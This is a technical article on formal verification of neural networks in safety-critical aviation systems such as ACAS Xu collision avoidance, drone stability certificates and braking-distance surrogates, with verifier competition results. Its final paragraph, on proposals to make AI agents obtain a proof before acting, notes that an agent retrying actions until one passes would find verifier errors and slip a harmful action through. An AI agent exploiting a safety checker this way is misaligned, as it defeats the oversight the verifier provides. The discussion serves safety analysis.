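Testing every point also deals with the rounding errors that can make a verifier's proof false on the flight computer. On the researchers' workstation, one VCAS decision takes about 46 microseconds, so running all 36.5 million points takes about 28 minutes. An applicant could repeat the whole test on the flight computer, though it would probably take longer.

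Storage is the weak point. The exceptions make up 99.4% of VCAS's total size, mainly because each takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. As built, however, both systems are larger than a plain list of the table's advisories, which needs no coordinates because the grid is regular. The researchers report reductions relative to the full system's table, which takes up at least 4 GiB but also stores scores and covers many more situations.

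Christensen and colleagues warn that a production system would be much larger. They estimate that the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each of HCAS's 40 networks. If 0.35% of those points were exceptions that needed storing, as in HCAS, and each took 21 bytes for five inputs and an advisory, the exceptions alone would take up about 3.5 GB, which exceeds 512 MB even with no undecided points.

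### When the scores matter

If a system needs only the advisories, a compressed table is a better solution than a network. Boniol and colleagues compressed each of the five ACAS Xu tables into a *binary decision diagram*, a chain of yes–no questions about the input that stores repeated parts only once. The diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, 11.9 MB in total, and give exactly the table's advisory at every grid point. On four small onboard computers, they took 3 to 7 microseconds per decision on average. Because this approach doesn't use a neural network, it avoids inconclusive results from neural network verifiers.

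But the diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu uses for more than choosing one advisory. When several aircraft are nearby, it combines the scores calculated for each. It also averages the scores over several possible positions, because its sensors are imprecise. Boniol and colleagues accept that their diagrams can't directly handle encounters with more than one other aircraft.

The networks of Damour and colleagues do produce scores, which is a good reason to prefer them. However, their proofs cover only which advisory scores best for one aircraft at a known position. Two sets of scores can agree on the best advisory for each aircraft and still lead to different advice when the system adds the scores across aircraft. To cover the full system, a verifier would have to prove that the network's scores stay close to the table's, a stricter property that would probably leave more boxes without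 a proof.

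## When an undecided result settles whether a component can be deployed

The ACAS Xu hybrid still works with millions of unproved boxes because failing to prove one box doesn't invalidate the proofs for the others. Some safety arguments can't be divided this way, and one undecided part invalidates the rest. The choice of verifier can then determine whether the component goes into service.

The difference is whether the property applies to each input separately, as "the output is at most 0.6" does. If a verifier proves that property for the two-neuron network on inputs from −1 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, the designer can use a fallback between 0.4 and 0.6, and both proofs still hold. With "the aircraft never collides", the controller's output at one moment helps determine its next input, so a proof about one moment is worth little without proofs about the moments that follow.

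### When every proof is needed

An authority can also create an all-or-nothing case by requiring a list of properties without exceptions. If all $n$ properties are true and the verifier independently leaves each one undecided with probability $u$, the chance of getting every proof is

$$(1-u)^n$$

With a failure rate of 1%, the 100 proofs in the earlier example had a 37% chance of all succeeding. With 186 proofs, the number of properties in the ACAS Xu benchmark, the chance falls to about 15%. Raising it to 90% would require a failure rate below about one in 1,800.

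Real failures are unlikely to be independent. The chance of a full set of proofs ranges from $1 - nu$ if no two failures ever occur together (zero here, because $nu$ exceeds 1) to $1 - u$, or 99%, if they always do. Most real cases probably lie between the figure for independent failures and 99%. Suppose one network in ten is difficult and the verifier leaves 10% of its properties undecided, while it settles every property of the other nine. The average failure rate is still 1%, but nine applicants in ten get all 186 proofs and the tenth has almost no chance of doing so.

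A second verifier also helps less if it tends to fail on the same properties as the first. If two sound verifiers each fail on 1% of properties, and their failures are independent, both fail on only 0.01%, and the chance of a full set rises from 15% to 98%. The second verifier adds nothing if both fail on exactly the same properties.

### Why one gap breaks a stability proof

Stability proofs for controllers are the clearest all-or-nothing case. As described earlier, a Lyapunov function $V$ gives each state of a machine an energy-like number that is zero at the target. The verifier has to prove, for every state $x$ with $V(x)$ below a threshold $c$, that the next state $x'$ satisfies

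$$V(x') \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed fraction such as 1%. The stability argument applies this inequality at the starting state, then at the next state, and so on. After $t$ steps, $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)^t$ times its starting value, which shrinks towards zero.

If the verifier leaves a small patch of states undecided, a machine that starts outside the patch may still move into it. Nobody has ruled out that $V$ rises there, or that the machine leaves the region or keeps returning to the patch forever. Even if the patch covers only a millionth of the region, machines that start in a large part of the region may pass through it. A fallback controller solves this problem only if someone proves that it lowers the same $V$ throughout the patch.

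The designer can save part of the region by lowering the threshold. If $V$ is at least $c'$ everywhere in the patch, the proof still covers all states with $V$ below $c'$, because a machine that starts there never reaches $c'$. But the remaining region can be much smaller. If $V$ is roughly quadratic and the machine has $d$ state variables, the volume of the region is proportional to $c^{d/2}$. For a drone with six variables, the designer loses seven-eighths of the proved region if the patch reaches down to half the threshold, and almost all of it if the patch is right beside the target.

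A *barrier certificate* defines a safe set as the states whose barrier value is below a threshold. The verifier must prove that every state in the set respects the safety limits and that the next state is also in the set. If it can't prove this for even one state, the certificate doesn't guarantee safety. Lowering the threshold to exclude that state doesn't automatically help. The smaller set needs its own proof, because the barrier's value can rise while the machine stays inside the original set.

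The 2026 competition included both kinds of certificate. In the Lyapunov problems, which Ladner and colleagues describe, a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion of a drone in a vertical plane. Each of the 80 problems covers a random ring of states where $V$ lies between two values. The table compares the number of true properties each tool proved and includes ACAS Xu for reference.

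| Tool | ACAS Xu (139 true) | Safety certificates (6 true) | Lyapunov rings (68 true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 6 | 68 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 6 | 68 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 5 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 6 | no result |
| CORA | 137 | 5 | no result |
| NNV | 130 | 1 | 0 |

Agate, the only other tool with a Lyapunov result, also proved none. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck refuted the remaining 12 rings as well. "No result" means the tool either didn't run on these problems or timed out on all of them.

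PyRAT is complete in theory for ReLU networks, but an applicant that relied on it for the drone would have had no stability proof. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the Lyapunov problems and built them with a training method designed around branch and bound, which may have favoured α,β-CROWN. But Vibecheck, from a different team, did equally well.

These results are not enough to certify a real drone. The applicant would need proofs for rings that cover the whole region, and no such proof exists for a region that includes any of the 12 false rings. Even a full set of proofs would apply only to the network that models the drone's motion, so the applicant would also have to bound the difference between that network and the drone.

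Retraining can help produce certificates, but it doesn't necessarily remove the need for an exact verifier. Yang and colleagues obtained verified certificates on all nine of their control tasks by retraining on counterexamples. They point out that counterexamples become extremely sparse in systems with many state variables, and that a single one invalidates the certificate. So they used an exact method for the last stage of training and for the proof.

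For systems with very few variables, engineers can instead use older methods that calculate the safe set on a grid of states. The work grows exponentially with the number of variables, so exact verification of networks is most valuable in a middle range, with too many variables for a grid but few enough for branch and bound. The controllers described earlier, with up to eight variables, are probably near the upper end of that range today.

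### Following a controller through time

A certificate compares each state with the next one. Another approach is to follow the whole system from its starting states and show that it never reaches a collision. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) did this for the ACAS Xu networks in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. They assumed that both aircraft fly at the same height, at 700 and 600 feet per second, and that the intruder flies straight. An encounter starts when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet, and a collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart.

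The method works on a small box of starting positions and headings at a time:

1. Calculate boxes that contain every position the intruder could occupy, relative to the drone, during the next second.
2. Bound the network's scores over the current box, and list every advisory it might give.
3. Follow each of these advisories separately through the next second.
4. Repeat for up to 20 seconds. The box of starting states is proved safe if no later box touches the collision circle and the intruder has left the 8,000-foot circle in every case.

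Each step adds some error, and the next step starts from the enlarged box. Suppose the drone makes a strong turn of 3 degrees per second. Seen from the drone, the intruder's possible positions rotate by 3 degrees each second. If they fill a square, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is wider by a factor of

$$\cos 3^\circ + \sin 3^\circ \approx 1.051$$

After 20 such steps the box is about 2.7 times as wide as the original square, although the true set of positions hasn't grown.

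The advisories cause a second kind of error. If a box contains some states where the network advises left and others where it advises right, the verifier must follow both. Five advisories over 20 steps could produce $5^{20}$ cases, about 95 trillion. Clavière and colleagues therefore merge the closest boxes that share a current advisory, so that no more than five remain at each step. Merging can add dangerous states that no flight would reach. Suppose one box contains drones that passed the intruder on the left, another contains drones that passed on the right, and all of them now fly straight. A box around both also contains the space between them, where the intruder may be.

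A complete verifier for a single pass through the network would make step 2 exact, but the boxes and the merging would still introduce errors, which only smaller starting boxes can reduce. Clavière and colleagues began with 198,764 boxes and split the undecided ones up to twice, into eight pieces each time. After about 12 days on a 24-core machine, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe, but only about 75% of those where the intruder approached from the front left or front right. They didn't search for collisions in the remaining 9.7% of starting states, so some of those may be unsafe.

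This kind of proof can be divided by starting state but not by time. If the verifier's result becomes inconclusive 12 seconds into an encounter, the proof for the first 11 seconds is useless for that box of starting states, but the proofs for other boxes still hold. Clavière and colleagues suggest a monitor that switches to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state. The fallback would handle 9.7% of starting states, though these could make up a larger or smaller share of real encounters.

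Irfan, Julian and colleagues reached a full proof for a related system in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They trained 50 smaller networks on an early version of ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones, and found no reachable collision under their assumptions about how the aircraft move. The networks were not robust everywhere, since a small change to some inputs could alter the advisory, but the later advisories still kept the aircraft apart. An applicant using these networks would have met a promise of no collisions but not a promise of robustness at every input.

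Such proofs depend heavily on what they assume. Clavière and colleagues criticise Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier closed-loop analysis of ACAS Xu because it evaluated positions only at separate instants and so could miss a collision between those instants. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) considered a much wider range of speeds and headings for the original networks and judged a full proof "currently out of reach of verification tools".

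They also ran a million random simulations for each of several sets of conditions. With all the variables free and the intruder flying straight at the same height, 0.0008% of the simulations, or about eight in a million, ended in a collision. (The figures must be percentages, as the column headings say, and not collisions per million simulations, as the caption says, because a million simulations can't produce a fraction of a collision.) In one set with a constantly turning intruder, the rate was 2.2%. The property is therefore false for these networks over this wider range, and a complete verifier would reject them just as an incomplete one does.

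### Braking distances

An aircraft's crew needs to know how much runway it will take to stop. According to *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), the physics models that authorities have already validated usually need too much memory and computing power to run on board. Airbus is therefore interested in using a small neural network, called a *surrogate*, that would imitate them. The same limits mean that the validated model isn't available as a fallback in flight.

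The most important property is that the network never underestimates the distance. This property applies to each input separately, and a designer can usually make it provable by adding a margin to the estimates. Suppose the network's worst underestimate is 20 metres, but the verifier can prove only that it is at most 50. The designer can add 50 metres to every estimate and then prove the property. Because the verifier's bound is loose, each estimate includes 30 metres more runway than necessary. That could make a crew divert unnecessarily from a short airfield, but it wouldn't prevent the network from being deployed.

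Monotonicity requires that a change that makes braking worse, such as extra weight, never shortens the estimated braking distance. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* applies an exact method to a braking-distance network and produces a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails. The refuted share is $L$, the undecided share is $U - L$, and the proved share is $1 - U$. More computing narrows the undecided share, but reducing the refuted share requires a better network. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, present this kind of analysis as support for a certification case.

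An undecided region matters more for monotonicity than its size suggests, because the property compares pairs of inputs. Suppose a verifier proves that the estimate rises with weight from 50 to 60 tonnes and from 65 to 75, but leaves the range between undecided. The network could still estimate 1,500 metres at 60 tonnes and 1,400 at 65, giving the heavier aircraft the shorter estimate. If weight is the only input, the designer can check for this by evaluating the network at 60 and 65 tonnes. If the estimate at 65 is at least as high as the one at 60, the designer can interpolate linearly between them. With several inputs, the designer has to compare estimates along the whole boundary of the undecided region, which needs its own proof.

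Airbus has also studied *local stability*, which requires the outputs to stay within set limits when the inputs change slightly. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes the limits for each output $i$ near an input $X$ as $l_i(X)$ and $u_i(X)$. The property holds if

$$\max_{Z}\ \max_i\ \max\big(f_i(Z) - u_i(X),\; l_i(X) - f_i(Z)\big) \le 0$$

where $Z$ ranges over the permitted changes to $X$, for example 5%. The property concerns one $X$ at a time, so an applicant can use a fallback around the inputs where it has no proof. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, check it with a mixture of empirical and formal methods on a different surrogate, which predicts stress in aircraft structures.

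A toy example suggests how much the choice of verifier could matter for networks this small. Urban analysed the twelve-ReLU landing network described earlier for a property that, like monotonicity, compares several runs of the network. With coarse splitting of the input space, interval arithmetic settled the property on 46.9% of the space and the tightest relaxation on 90.6%. When the pieces could be half as wide, DeepPoly settled it on the whole space in under three seconds. At its most thorough setting, interval arithmetic took over a minute and still left 15.6% undecided. A good relaxation with some splitting was enough here, but a network for real use would probably be much larger.

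Collins Aerospace contributed a more realistic test to the competition, with three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. The 62 properties include robustness, monotonicity and limits on the output. Seven tools each settled all 62, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17, so an applicant could have used any of the seven. In another set, all 50 monotonicity properties of ACAS Xu networks were false, and four of the five tools with results refuted every one.

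Exhaustive testing may be an alternative for braking distance too, if the product rounds its inputs to a grid. Christensen and colleagues argue that testing every grid point is equivalent to formal verification over the rounded inputs, and that it provides the evidence of stability EASA asks for without separate tests. Six inputs with 100 values each give $10^{12}$ combinations. Testing them all would take one processor about a year and a half, or 500 processors about a day, at the 46 microseconds per decision that Christensen and colleagues measured for one of their collision-avoidance systems. Checking monotonicity this way wouldn't require the physics model, since it only compares the network's estimates at neighbouring points.

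### Five conditions for completeness to decide

Completeness settles whether an applicant can deploy a component only if all of these hold:

1. The property is true.
2. Relaxations fail to prove it.
3. An exact method finishes in the time available.
4. Retraining doesn't yield an acceptable network that relaxations can prove.
5. No affordable fallback or other evidence would satisfy the authority.

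The table applies them to the cases above and to the ACAS Xu hybrid.

| Case | Property true? | Relaxations fail? | Exact method finishes? | Retraining enough? | Fallback or other evidence? | Does completeness decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, box by box | in most boxes | in some boxes | in most boxes | partly | the lookup table | no, it saves memory |
| Drone stability | in 68 of 80 rings | probably | yes, with two tools | unknown | another controller | yes, for the network |
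| ACAS Xu, whole encounters | not from every start | yes | no | untested | another controller | no |
| Braking distance | partly unknown | on the toy network, with coarse splitting | on small networks | often, or a margin | exhaustive tests, if inputs are rounded | probably not |

The drone comes closest to meeting all five conditions. Even after certified training, its stability proof needed branch and bound, and nobody has shown that further training would have removed that need without shrinking the region where stability is proven. But engineers can already make a drone hover without a neural network, so rejecting the network wouldn't ground the drone. Completeness would determine whether the whole product could be deployed only if the network did something that no existing controller can do, such as recover from larger disturbances.

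Evidence other than a proof is hardest to obtain where a failure would be catastrophic. Clavière and colleagues quote a typical aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An applicant relying on operation alone would need about three billion failure-free hours to support this with 95% confidence. No company can fly that much before approval, but simulation can cover that many hours, as it did in EUROCONTROL's comparison of ACAS Xa with TCAS II. The strength of simulation evidence depends on the quality of the simulated encounters, whereas a proof covers every input in its region, however rare.

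Sometimes it is unclear whether even the first condition holds. In a set of 50 adaptive cruise control problems, the competition credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs and Vibecheck with 17 counterexamples. That makes 51 results, so it must have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least one property. Its rule on near misses allows this. Whether such a property is true may depend on how the product's computer rounds numbers, and an authority would be unwise to approve a deployment that depends on it.

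### Networks too large for exact methods

If no exact method finishes, the third condition fails, and a complete verifier accepts only what its relaxations prove. It then proves no designs that an incomplete verifier can't, so switching verifiers changes neither safety nor which products are approved. This is already true, or nearly true, of most of the adversarially trained image classifiers described earlier.

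The size of network a verifier can handle depends on the number of undecided ReLUs, which grows with the input region as well as with the network. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the limit at a few thousand neurons and proposes statistical certification for anything larger, but that limit is too low for some properties. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The permitted changes to the input ranged from a single pixel to the whole image.

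Near the limit, an applicant may not know which verifier's results to trust. In one set of 200 robustness problems for small vision transformers, which are image networks built on the same design as language models, α,β-CROWN proved 123 and ACT proved all 200. If ACT's proofs are correct, the 77 problems that α,β-CROWN left unproved were false alarms that a better tool could clear. But ACT made ten errors elsewhere in the competition. The set's designers also warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most of the problems with known counterexamples. An authority would want independently checkable proofs before it relied on the extra 77.

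For large language models, the choice between complete and incomplete verifiers currently makes almost no difference. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held for the US National Science Foundation, says that strong formal bounds on the models' behaviour are difficult to obtain in practice. It also says that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has stated them mathematically. Even a complete verifier can't help an applicant who has no precise property to prove.

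Some researchers nevertheless propose that an advanced AI should need a proof before it acts. *Science of Safe AI* suggests building formal verification into AI agents' workflow so that they follow a specification written in advance. The verifier would check a plan or a piece of code, which can be much smaller than the model that wrote it, and an "unknown" would block the action. If that happened to 1% of safe actions independently, an agent would complete a task of 200 actions without a block only 13% of the time. It could look for another action that the verifier can prove, with some delay and loss of quality. It could also wait, but waiting isn't always safe, for example halfway through a medical procedure. Participants in the workshop similarly worried that overestimating the worst case could make systems so cautious that they become less safe. A more complete verifier would block fewer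 safe actions, but it would also need to be sound, because an agent that keeps trying actions until one passes will sooner or later find any errors in the verifier, and a false "proved" would let a harmful action through.
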